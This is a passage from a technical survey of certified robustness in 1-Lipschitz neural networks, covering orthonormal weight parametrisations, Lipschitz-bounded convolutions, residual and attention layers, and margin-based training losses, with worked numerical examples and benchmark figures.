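A reimplementation should follow the equations in the paper rather than its printed algorithm. The algorithm puts the projected gradient straight into the exponential without first forming the skew-symmetric matrix A, so the result would generally not be orthonormal. The standard optimiser Adam, which LipNeXt adapts, divides each entry of the update by a running average based on that entry's squared gradients. This division keeps the matrix skew-symmetric if the averages come from A, because entries in mirrored positions of A have equal squares.

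*Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025) gives a version of Adam that divides the whole matrix by a single number, so the direction of the update does not change. This version also re-projects the accumulated momentum at every step, because the directions that preserve orthonormality change as X moves. The step ends with a retraction, which is any map back to the set of orthonormal matrices, such as the exponential, the Cayley transform or the polar factor.

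Another family of optimisers restores orthonormality gradually. Each update in the landing algorithm is the sum of two terms, one that reduces the loss by moving along the set of orthonormal matrices and one that moves the weights back towards that set. *The sketched landing method for large-scale optimization under orthogonality constraints* (2026) estimates both terms using small random matrices. *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) combines the gradual correction with orthonormalised momentum similar to Muon's.

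Landing is a soft constraint during training, but a certificate depends only on the finished weights. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025), which uses landing to compare dynamical systems, applies a single projection at the end when exact orthogonality is needed. The same step would work for a classifier, provided that accuracy and margins are measured again after the projection.

### Layers that change the width

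A layer with more outputs than inputs needs a tall matrix with orthonormal columns, and one with fewer outputs needs a wide matrix with orthonormal rows. Björck iteration, the polar factor and the Cholesky method work directly on tall matrices whose columns are linearly independent. For a wide matrix, one can apply them to its transpose and then transpose the result.

The other constructions start from square matrices. Lai and colleagues build a square matrix whose size is the larger of the two widths, then delete the surplus rows or columns. If they delete columns, the remaining columns are still orthonormal, and likewise for rows.

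The Cayley transform also has a version for tall matrices, which Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues include in their software library (*Orthogonium*, 2025). It splits the parameters into a square block U and a remaining block V, and sets A = U − Uᵀ + VᵀV. The top block of the weight matrix is (I + A)⁻¹(I − A) and the bottom block is −2V(I + A)⁻¹. If U is a single number and V is 0.5, then A is 0.25 and the result is the column (0.6, −0.8)ᵀ, which has length 1.

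The LipNeXt update works only for square matrices. Multiplying a tall matrix on the right by a rotation mixes its columns but doesn't change the space they span, so training could not reach most tall orthonormal matrices. LipNeXt keeps the same width throughout its main layers, so their weight matrices are square. Optimisers that project the gradient and then apply a suitable retraction can handle tall matrices.

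### Choosing a method

Brau and colleagues do not rank the methods, because the best choice depends on the architecture, the available memory and computing power, and the radius to certify. Some practical advice still follows from the formulas. Björck iteration is a safe default for layers of moderate width, since stopping it early gives a looser bound that still holds. The Cholesky method and the Cayley transform don't require choosing a number of iterations. For very wide square layers, updating the weights directly saves the most computation, but it requires a special optimiser and regular resets.

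Spectral normalisation and AOL suit networks that should be free to shrink some directions, or for which full orthonormality would take too much computation. A penalty is reasonable for general robustness, but a certificate also requires either a final projection or a bound computed from the measured norms.

Orthogonium, a library for the neural network framework PyTorch, provides ready-made versions of these layers, which are easy to get wrong when written from scratch. For dense layers, it offers Björck iteration, the exponential, Gram–Schmidt, the Cayley transform and the Cholesky method through a single interface, so they are easy to swap. It can also apply spectral normalisation first to make these methods more stable. For the exponential, the library divides A by its spectral norm before summing the series. This controls the truncation error but also limits each rotation to one radian,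 or about 57 degrees.

### Reading the singular values

After training, the designer should compute the singular values of every weight matrix. Boissin and colleagues warn that convergence can depend on the learning rate, weight decay and number of repeats, so a method that worked in one training run may fail in another.

A largest singular value above 1 means that the layer is not 1-Lipschitz. The remedy is to run more iterations, project the matrix again or include the measured norm in the network's bound. Singular values well below 1 leave the certificate valid but suggest that the layer is not using the full bound. Such values are normal with spectral normalisation and AOL, but with Björck iteration they usually mean that the iteration stopped too early or that θ has nearly dependent columns.

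A single measure of overall error can miss a large deviation in one singular value. Suppose that WᵀW − I has a Frobenius norm of 0.1 for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. Every singular value could be about 1.0016, or one could be about 1.049 and the rest exactly 1. Over twenty such layers, the weights could stretch a vector by up to about 3% in the first case and 160% in the second.

The tolerance for singular values in Orthogonium's automated tests ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. Twenty layers at the looser limit could together stretch distances by about 10%, so passing these tests does not justify setting the Lipschitz bound to exactly 1.

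The same kind of test works for activations, using the singular values of the Jacobian at sampled inputs. Boissin and colleagues used it to find that the original code for the Householder activation, an alternative to MaxMin, lacked a factor of 1/√2. Each use of the activation could therefore stretch distances by √2, and ten such layers could make a certified radius up to 32 times too large, even with perfectly orthonormal weights.

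## Bounding convolutions, residual blocks and attention

The methods in the previous section work on full weight matrices, but image classifiers rely mostly on convolutions, which slide a small kernel of weights over the image and compute the same weighted sums at every position. A convolution is a linear map and could be written as a single matrix and made orthonormal, but for 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image that matrix would have over four billion entries. Practical methods therefore work with the kernel, although its singular values do not show how far the convolution can stretch distances.

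### Why an orthonormal kernel matrix is not enough

At each position, a convolution takes the patch of input values under the kernel as a vector and multiplies it by the kernel matrix. Neighbouring patches overlap, so with a one-dimensional kernel of width 2k+1, each input value appears in up to 2k+1 patches. The patches together can then have up to 2k+1 times the squared length of the input. Cisse and colleagues therefore bound the convolution's Lipschitz constant by √(2k+1) times the spectral norm of the kernel matrix. For a 3 by 3 kernel, each value appears in up to nine patches, so the factor is √9 = 3.

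A convolution can stretch distances even when its kernel matrix is orthonormal. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1)/√3 has a matrix with a single row of norm 1, but it turns a long signal of 1s into a signal of √3s. Ten 3 by 3 layers could each stretch distances by a factor of 3 in the same way, for a total factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Parseval networks divide each convolution's output by √(2k+1). The bound then holds for every orthonormal kernel matrix, but the correction is often much too strong. The kernel (0, 1, 0) copies its input and needs no correction, yet the division shrinks its output to 58% of the input. If ten 3 by 3 layers each copied their input, the division would shrink the margins by a factor of 59,049.

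AOL, the rescaling method from the previous section, adapts to the kernel. It adds up the absolute values of the dot products between the kernel and its shifted copies. For (1, 1, 1)/√3, the dot products are 1 with no shift, 2/3 for a shift of one place in either direction, and 1/3 for a shift of two places in either direction. The total is 3, so AOL divides the kernel by its square root, √3. For (0, 1, 0), the total is 1, and AOL leaves the kernel unchanged. With several channels, the sum also includes the overlaps between channels, and AOL rescales each input channel separately.

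Spectral normalisation also works for convolutions if the power iteration alternates between the full convolution and its transpose. Running it on the kernel matrix alone would ignore the overlaps between input patches.

### One matrix for each frequency

A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves and, with the right scaling, preserves its Euclidean norm. Under circular padding, which treats the signal's last value as next to its first, a convolution acts on each frequency separately. With c input and c output channels, it multiplies the c values at each frequency by a c by c complex matrix. The convolution preserves the norm of every signal exactly when each of these matrices preserves the norm of every vector.

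Brau and colleagues explain that any formula for dense orthonormal matrices can therefore be applied frequency by frequency, with the conjugate transpose replacing the ordinary transpose. The Cayley method uses the Cayley transform, LOT uses the polar factor, and BRO uses the block reflector.

For a circular signal of four values, the kernel (1, 1, 1)/√3 multiplies the four frequencies by 1.73, 0.58, −0.58 and 0.58. The polar factor of a single nonzero real number is its sign, so LOT would replace these factors with 1, 1, −1 and 1. Transforming back gives a kernel that is 0.5 at the centre and both neighbours and −0.5 at the remaining position. The new convolution preserves the norm of every signal, but its kernel covers all four positions instead of three.

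The same thing happens with images. A kernel as large as the image would be very slow to apply directly, so each layer of these networks transforms its input to the frequency domain, multiplies it by the matrices and transforms the result back, during both training and prediction. A program can compute the matrices once after training and store them, but it cannot avoid the two transforms.

Arithmetic on complex numbers adds to the training time because standard software does not support it well at low precision. Hu and colleagues compared training times on ImageNet, adjusted to the same hardware. BRONet, a network of BRO layers with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes per epoch. LipNeXt, which has a billion parameters and uses no Fourier transforms, took 8.9 minutes.

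Circular padding puts opposite edges of an image next to each other, so a network may combine the sky with the ground. To avoid this, methods based on Fourier transforms often add a border of zeros before the circular convolution and crop the output afterwards. The bound still holds because adding zeros does not change distances, the convolution preserves them, and cropping cannot increase them. However, cropping discards whatever the convolution moved into the border, so the layer no longer preserves every length.

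### Building the convolution from small kernels

BCOP, from the paper by Li and colleagues on gradient attenuation, keeps the kernel small by composing simple convolutions that each preserve length. In one dimension, the basic step is

yᵢ = Pxᵢ + (I − P)xᵢ₊₁,

where xᵢ is the vector of channels at position i and P is a projection. The step splits every vector into two perpendicular parts and moves one of them by one position. By Pythagoras, ‖yᵢ‖² = ‖Pxᵢ‖² + ‖(I − P)xᵢ₊₁‖². Summed over a circular signal, this gives the squared length of the input, because each part of each vector appears exactly once.

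Each step widens the kernel by one position. For images, BCOP combines a horizontal and a vertical step, so a k by k kernel takes 2(k − 1) projections and one orthonormal matrix. Björck iteration produces these projections and the matrix from free parameters. After training, multiplying out the steps gives an ordinary k by k kernel that can be stored, so prediction takes no longer than in an unconstrained network.

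SOC uses the exponential of a convolution. It starts with a kernel θ and subtracts its transpose, which has the spatial positions reversed and the input and output channels swapped. The result A is a skew-symmetric convolution, and the layer computes

x + A⋆x + A⋆A⋆x/2 + A⋆A⋆A⋆x/6 + …,

where ⋆ means convolution. Each further term takes one more convolution with the same small kernel. Araujo and colleagues put the total at 6 to 12 per layer, and prediction needs them too because the combined kernel grows with every term.

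As with dense matrices, cutting off the series introduces a small error. If A has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the series stops at the sixth power, the error is at most 1/7!, or about 0.0002. Over twenty layers, these errors could let the network stretch distances by about 0.4%, which the certified bound should include.

| Method | Preserves length with circular padding | Work at prediction time |
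|---|---|---|
| Parseval correction | No | One convolution |
| AOL | Nearly, after training | One convolution |
| BCOP | Yes | One convolution |
| SOC | Up to the cut-off error | 6 to 12 convolutions |
| Cayley, LOT, BRO | Yes | Two Fourier transforms and a multiplication |

### Replacing convolutions with shifts

Brau and colleagues know of no optimiser update that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt avoids this problem by using no convolution kernels.

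Many efficient networks split a convolution into two steps. The first applies a separate small kernel to each channel, and the second uses a matrix to mix the channels at each position. Hu and colleagues proved that if the first step has to preserve length, it has almost nothing to learn. With circular padding and a stride of one pixel, a single-channel convolution preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

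To preserve length, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. Suppose a one-dimensional kernel has several nonzero entries, the first being a and the last b. When a shifted copy's first nonzero entry lines up with the original's last, no other nonzero entries overlap. The dot product is then ab, which is not zero, so the kernel cannot preserve length. The same argument applies to images if we read the kernel's entries row by row.

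The shifted copy must not wrap around and overlap the original on the other side. A k by k kernel meets this condition if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high. The four-value kernel in the Fourier example is an exception to the theorem because it is as long as its signal. The published theorem omits the condition, and its proof does not cover such exceptions, but small kernels easily meet it.

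LipNeXt therefore uses fixed shifts and learns only the matrices around them. It divides the channels into five groups. One group stays in place and the other four move by one pixel, each in a different direction. The full block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where S is the shift, R and M are orthonormal matrices that mix channels, b is a bias, and σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The matrix R lets training choose which combinations of channels move. Together, R, S and Rᵀ work like a BCOP step with five perpendicular parts instead of two. Information travels one pixel per block, so distant parts of an image can interact only in a deep network.

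The term p is a learned pattern that marks each position. Adding it to two inputs does not change the distance between them. It compensates for circular padding, which gives the network no information about where the edges are. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, LipNeXt reached 73.2% certified accuracy with circular padding and p, 72.1% with circular padding alone and 72.4% with zero padding alone.

The share of channels that move matters much more. A quarter move by default, and certified accuracy fell to 53.6% when none moved and to 67.4% when all did. Hu and colleagues suggest that moving every channel makes the network lose information about where features were.

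### Residual blocks

A residual block adds its input to the output of some inner layers h, which gives x + h(x). The direct path helps deep networks train, but it loosens the bound. If h has a Lipschitz constant of L, the block has a constant of at most 1 + L, by the rule for adding branches. When h returns its input unchanged, the block doubles every distance, and twenty such blocks multiply distances by about a million.

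Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)h(x), and learn an α between 0 and 1. If h is 1-Lipschitz, so is the average. But averaging shortens the vector when x and h(x) point in different directions. With α = 1/2, the average has 71% of the length of x if h rotates every vector by 90 degrees, and is zero if h(x) = −x.

Convex potential layers (CPL) and SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) avoid much of this loss by choosing h so that it opposes differences in the input. Both have the form

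f(x) = x − 2θT⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b).

Each column of θ holds the weights of one neuron. T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries that satisfies the condition from the previous section, ‖θz‖² ≤ zᵀTz for every z.

With one input, one neuron of weight 1, T = 1 and no bias, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. In higher dimensions, a single neuron with a unit weight vector and T = 1 folds the space by reflecting every input that activates the neuron across its activation boundary and leaving the other inputs in place.

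The proof that these layers are 1-Lipschitz, due to Araujo and colleagues, uses the same property of ReLU as LipSDP. Suppose that the input changes by u. The inputs to the neurons then change by s = θᵀu, and their outputs change by some t, where each tᵢ lies between 0 and sᵢ. The layer's output changes by u − 2θT⁻¹t, whose squared length is

‖u‖² − 4uᵀθT⁻¹t + 4‖θT⁻¹t‖².

Since uᵀθ = sᵀ, the middle term equals −4 Σ sᵢtᵢ/Tᵢ. By the condition on T, with z = T⁻¹t, the last term is at most 4 Σ tᵢ²/Tᵢ. The squared length is therefore at most

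‖u‖² − 4 Σ tᵢ(sᵢ − tᵢ)/Tᵢ.

No term in the sum is negative, so the output never changes by more than ‖u‖. The proof also works for tanh and sigmoid, but not for MaxMin, because sorting can change a neuron's output even when its own input stays the same.

CPL and SLL differ only in T. CPL sets every entry to ‖θ‖², as spectral normalisation does. SLL uses

Tᵢ = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ| qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the positive numbers qᵢ are learned along with the weights. If they are all equal, this is the choice that AOL makes. Both layers work for convolutions if θ and θᵀ stand for a convolution and its transpose.

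An unnecessarily large T does less harm in a CPL or SLL layer than in a plain layer. Dividing by a large T shrinks a plain layer's output towards zero, but it only moves a CPL or SLL layer closer to the identity, which preserves length. SLL layers are also fairly fast. On CIFAR-10, Araujo and colleagues report 20 seconds per epoch for an SLL network with 41 million parameters, 30 seconds for a Cayley network with 21 million and 52 seconds for a SOC network with 27 million.

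Even a small numerical adjustment to the formula can break the Lipschitz bound. The original SLL code added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but training can make qᵢ just as small. For the single neuron above with q = 10⁻⁶, the added term would halve T, and the layer would compute x − 4ReLU(x), which has a slope of −3 for positive inputs. The published certificates were therefore invalid. With corrected layers, the largest CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 27.3% to about 21%. One correction replaces each q with its exponential, which is always positive.

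### Normalisation, pooling and striding

Batch normalisation, a standard part of image classifiers, rescales each channel to a similar spread. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so each image's scores also depend on the other images in its batch. At prediction time it uses stored values and multiplies each channel by γ/√(v + ε), where γ is a learned factor, v is the stored variance and ε is a small constant. If γ is 1 and a channel's standard deviation is 0.1, this stretches distances in that channel about tenfold.

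A certifier can multiply the network's bound by the largest of these factors. The simpler solution is to leave out batch normalisation, or to have it only subtract a stored mean, which does not change distances.

Layer normalisation, common in transformers, is worse because it divides each token (the vector for one patch of an image or piece of text) by its own standard deviation. As Brau and colleagues point out, the gain grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero. Adding 10⁻⁵ to the variance limits the gain to about 316, which is still far too large for a useful certificate.

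Pooling combines neighbouring values to make the image smaller. Averaging m values has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√m, so average pooling over separate 2 by 2 windows has a constant of only 1/2. Multiplying its output by 2 recovers the lost margin without exceeding the bound.

Max pooling over non-overlapping windows is 1-Lipschitz. If the windows overlap, one value can affect several outputs. With 3 by 3 windows and a stride of two, a value can fall in up to four windows, so the bound is √4 = 2.

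LipNeXt ends with a different pooling, which replaces each channel with its Euclidean length over all positions. This is 1-Lipschitz because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. It discards the positions and signs of the values but keeps their overall length.

A convolution with a stride of 2 computes its output only at every second position in each direction. This is the same as computing every output and discarding three quarters of them, so the bound still holds, but information can be lost. To avoid this loss, the network can first rearrange each 2 by 2 block of pixels into four channels at a single position, which preserves every length. An orthonormal matrix can then mix the channels.

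Striding also reduces the overlap between patches. With a 3 by 3 kernel and a stride of 2, each input value appears in at most four patches, so the Parseval correction falls from 3 to 2. If the stride equals the kernel's width, the patches do not overlap and an orthonormal kernel matrix needs no correction.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

In a transformer's self-attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. To set the weights, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query vector with every token's key vector. A softmax then turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1.

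Suppose an attention layer receives three single-number tokens, x, a and −a, and uses them directly as queries, keys and values. At x = 0, all the first token's dot products are zero, so its attention weights are equal and its output is 0. If x rises slightly, attention weight moves from −a to a, and the output rises (2a² + 1)/3 times as fast as x. This slope is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. It grows without limit as a increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every a.

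Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its input tokens cannot exceed a fixed size. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with input size and the number of tokens. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), the constant for inputs of bounded size grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image transformer can have a finite bound, but the bound becomes very large if earlier layers enlarge the tokens.

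### Attempts to bound transformers

One solution is to replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between the query and the key. If both are computed with the same matrix, distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example above, the weights on a and −a would be close to zero for large a, and so would their effect on the slope. The bound no longer depends on the magnitude of the input, but Luo and colleagues report that it grows like √n log n for n tokens. Going from 64 to 256 tokens multiplies this factor by about 2.7 in every layer.

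LipsFormer (2023) modifies a vision transformer mainly to make training stable. It subtracts the mean instead of applying layer normalisation, compares queries and keys by the angle between them, puts a small weight on the inner layers of each residual block, and initialises the weights with a controlled spectral norm. It does not constrain the weights after initialisation.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept the weights constrained throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and computed each residual block as

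((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

where N is the number of layers. They also divided the dot products by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. Two vectors whose entries have a typical size of 1 can have a dot product as large as d, so dividing by d keeps the result at or below 1. With these changes, and a further factor of 1/3 because each token serves as query, key and value, attention is 1-Lipschitz as long as the tokens stay below a fixed size.

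A small model trained on Shakespeare's text had a bound below 2 and predicted what came next with 60% accuracy. Larger models, with 145 million parameters, had to predict the next token in text from the internet:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
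| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The model with a small bound lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy, and the one that matched the baseline had a bound too large to certify anything. The bounds grow this fast because larger weights allow larger tokens, which raise the bound for attention in every later layer. The true constants may be much smaller than the bounds. In a test on 393,000 tokens, no internal value in the model that matched the baseline exceeded 160, while the baseline reached 148,480, although small values do not prove that the slopes are small.

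Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks, because Newhouse and colleagues measure the change in the vector of scores by the root mean square of its entries. If a model chooses among 50,000 tokens, a single score can change by √50,000, or about 224, times this measure. The paper reports no certified accuracy for its transformers, and it tests robustness only on small image classifiers without attention.

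Furuya and colleagues apply the idea behind CPL to attention. Their layer subtracts η times the weighted average from the token instead of adding it. If the other tokens stay fixed, the layer's Jacobian is I − ηC, where C measures the spread of the transformed tokens. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and B², where B is the greatest length of any transformed token. Choosing η ≤ 2/B² therefore keeps the Jacobian's eigenvalues between −1 and 1.

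This makes the layer 1-Lipschitz with respect to one token while the others stay fixed. An attacker who changes an image can alter every token at once, and the paper proves only that some finite constant exists for changes to the other tokens. The right η depends on how large the tokens can become in each layer, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to estimate. The paper is purely theoretical.

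They also cite two proposals for attention layers that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) and *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence* (2026). Another paper they cite, *LipShiFT* (2025), pursues certified robustness with a shift-based vision transformer.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Bounded attention may help stabilise training, but convolutions and shifts remain the better choice for useful certificates on images.

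## Training the network to have large margins

The certified radius depends on the Lipschitz bound, which the constraint on the weights fixes, and the margin, which training determines. A badly chosen loss can leave the margins so small that the certified radii, though valid, are close to zero.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture twice on CIFAR-10, changing only one number in the loss. One version had 93.2% ordinary accuracy but 0% certified accuracy at the usual radius of 36/255. The other had 76.8% ordinary accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

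### Why the scale of the scores matters

Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the true class. An ordinary network can lower this loss on images it already classifies correctly by enlarging its weights, which does not enlarge any certified radius. The Lipschitz bound prevents a 1-Lipschitz network from doing this, because its scores for two images can differ by at most the distance between the images.

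If the scores are again 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the certified radius is 0.354, two and a half times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. But softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 52%, so training with cross-entropy still tends to widen the margin.

The temperature t changes this by dividing the scores before the softmax. With t = 0.1, the probability rises to 99.3% and the push nearly disappears. With t = 0.01 and two classes, a margin of 0.05 is enough for the same probability, although its certified radius is only 0.035. At a very low temperature, training therefore almost stops widening margins while the certificates are still tiny. At a high temperature, training pushes almost equally on every image, which raises the average margin even when this means misclassifying hard images.

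The loss in Prach and Lampert's experiment divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant k. With k = 0, multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so minimizing the loss does not require large margins. The second version used k = 0.1, which raises the loss when the scores differ by much less than 0.1.

If the network has no fixed Lipschitz constant, the loss also has to include the Lipschitz bound L, because a large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius.

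### Losses that aim for a radius

Let M be the true class's score minus the highest other score. It equals the margin if the prediction is correct and is negative if it is wrong. An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε when M is greater than √2·L·ε. The hinge loss measures how far the image falls short:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

This loss is zero for images that already meet the target, so training does nothing to give them a reserve.

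Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, adds √2·c·L to every wrong class's score before applying cross-entropy, where c is the radius to aim for:

−log [exp(F_y) / (exp(F_y) + Σ exp(F_j + √2·c·L))].

Here F_y is the true class's score, and the sum covers every other class j. The network has to classify the image correctly even after every other class's score rises, relative to the true class's, by as much as a perturbation of size c could raise it. The weights have no hard constraint, so the program estimates L at every training step and computes gradients through the estimate. Training can then lower the loss by widening the margin or by reducing L. Estimating L takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

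A later version adds a temperature. Brau and colleagues trace it to the 2022 paper that introduced AOL, and write it as

t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F − m·e_y)/t), y),

where m is the offset and e_y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Subtracting m from the true class's score has the same effect as adding m to all the others, so Lipschitz-margin training is the case with t = 1 and m = √2·c·L.

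With two classes, this loss equals t·log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)). As t approaches zero, it becomes the hinge loss with target m. As t grows, it approaches a straight line in M, so extra margin lowers the loss equally on every image.

Suppose we want a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes to certify a radius of 0.141, which requires a margin of 0.2. Image A has a margin of 0.5 and is already certified, but image B has a margin of 0.1 and is not. The table shows how fast each loss falls as an image's margin grows, which determines how strongly training pushes that margin up.

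| Loss | Image A (certified) | Image B (not certified) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0 | 1 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Suppose a change to the weights would raise A's margin by 0.020 and lower B's by 0.015. This change reduces the ordinary cross-entropy, because A's loss falls slightly more than B's rises. With an offset of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.25, B's loss rises about twice as much as A's falls, so training moves the weights the other way.

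GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, trains the extra "not certified" output along with the ordinary classes. The score of this output is

F_⊥ = (highest score among the classes not predicted) + √2·L·ε,

and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy over all the outputs. The extra output is never the right answer, so training pushes its score below that of the true class. For the scores 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1 with L = 1, it is 0.9 at a radius of 0.141, and the prediction is certified. At a radius of 0.5 it is 1.41, which exceeds 1.2, so the network outputs "not certified".

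EMMA, short for Efficiently Margin Maximization, gives each wrong class its own offset m_j:

−log [exp(F_y) / (exp(F_y) + Σ exp(F_j + m_j))].

EMMA recalculates these offsets for each image during training. Brau and colleagues explain that the large radius then applies to the rival class that is close, rather than equally to every class. LipNeXt is trained with EMMA.

Fazlyab and colleagues put the radius itself into the loss. For each rival j, let r_j be the gap between the true class and j, divided by the Lipschitz constant for that pair. The certified radius is the smallest r_j, which they replace with the smooth approximation

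R = −(1/a) · log Σ exp(−a·r_j),

where a controls the sharpness. For correctly classified images, they add to cross-entropy a term that shrinks as R grows. In the earlier example with separate constants, the values were 0.79 for "dog" and 0.55 for "truck", and a = 10 gives R = 0.54. R never exceeds the smallest r_j, so it is still a valid radius, but it depends on every rival and so lets training push on all of them at once.

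### Limiting the push on easy images

Some losses reward wide margins too much. Certificate regularisation subtracts γ·max(M, 0) from cross-entropy, where M is the margin and γ sets the strength. This term rewards each further increase in a positive margin equally, however wide the margin already is. Lai and colleagues add that the term's gradient is discontinuous at M = 0 and can dominate the gradient of cross-entropy.

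Their alternative for BRONet, logit annealing, reduces the push on images with wide margins:

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p, where p is the true class's probability under softmax((F − ξ·e_y)/T).

Their usual settings are a temperature T of 0.75, an offset ξ of 2 and β = 5. Without the factor (1 − p)^β, the loss is the cross-entropy with offset and temperature described above. With two classes, the gradient of that simpler loss with respect to the margin is 54% as large at a margin of 2 as at a margin of 0.1. Annealing reduces this to about 5%.

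The table gives the certified radii from their comparison of losses on CIFAR-100.

| Loss | Median radius | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 |
| With certificate regularisation | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 |

Annealing raised the median radius more than certificate regularisation did and increased the spread less. On ImageNet, switching an earlier network to the annealing loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at radius 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. The effect on CIFAR-10 was small and mixed. For the larger BRONet, certified accuracy rose from 70.2% to 70.6% at 36/255 and fell from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

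Lai and colleagues explain the benefit by arguing that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every training image a wide margin. They support this with a theorem that the training loss cannot fall far below the error rate on new data if a measure of the network's capacity is small. But their upper bound on this capacity is proportional to the average Euclidean length of an input. CIFAR images typically have a length above 10, so for a 1-Lipschitz network with margins of ordinary size, the bound is too large for the theorem to rule anything out.

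There is also direct evidence against the explanation, at least for CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 epochs with an offset of √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1. It certified almost all training images at that radius. Annealing still seems useful on harder datasets, but perhaps for a different reason.

### Choosing the training radius

The training radius is usually somewhat larger than the radius to be certified, because margins tend to be smaller on new images. Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius for their ImageNet networks to 1.5 times the test radius. Prach and Lampert usually use an offset of 0.25, which corresponds to a radius of 0.177, or 1.25 times 36/255.

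A larger training radius generally lowers ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained separate two-billion-parameter networks for two ImageNet radii. The network trained for radius 36/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that radius. For the network trained for radius 1, the corresponding figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. Raising the temperature also improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

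If the radius c is far too large, the network may learn almost nothing. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that for an extremely large c, the best solution to their loss is a constant function. M and L both scale with the scores, so M − √2·c·L does too. If this quantity is negative for most images, shrinking every score towards zero lowers the loss.

A hard constraint prevents the network from shrinking the offset along with its scores, because the Lipschitz bound stays at 1. But a huge offset then makes the gradient of the loss almost equally large for every image, as a high temperature does.

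Prach and Lampert found no setting of their loss that gave both high ordinary accuracy and high certified accuracy. They do not think the two are incompatible, since people recognise images accurately and are not fooled by small perturbations. They attribute the problem mainly to a lack of training data.

### How much data certified accuracy needs

Enlarging a network can raise its ordinary accuracy but lower its certified accuracy, a form of overfitting. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters, its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Even larger networks showed the same pattern. Adding training images generated by a diffusion model raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9%. With the extra images, a network twice as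 large did slightly better.

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data alone by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points to certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. With enough training, fully connected and convolutional networks performed about equally well, which they do not in ordinary classification.

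If each doubling of the data adds five points of accuracy, going from 62% to 92% would take six doublings, or 64 times as much data. The true requirement is probably higher, because progress slows at high accuracy. The MNIST curve, for example, flattened near the top.

They also constructed an example in which accurate classification is easy but robust classification needs an enormous amount of data. Each input has 16 large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature gives the same label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature to label every input correctly. A small perturbation can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule from examples. 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of the 65,536 combinations. For the rest, the classifier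 can only guess, so its robust accuracy averages below 51%.

CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images each explains. Removing the first 512 left about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified 85% of the test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of about 9%, no better than guessing. Ordinary networks can therefore use faint patterns that small perturbations can erase.

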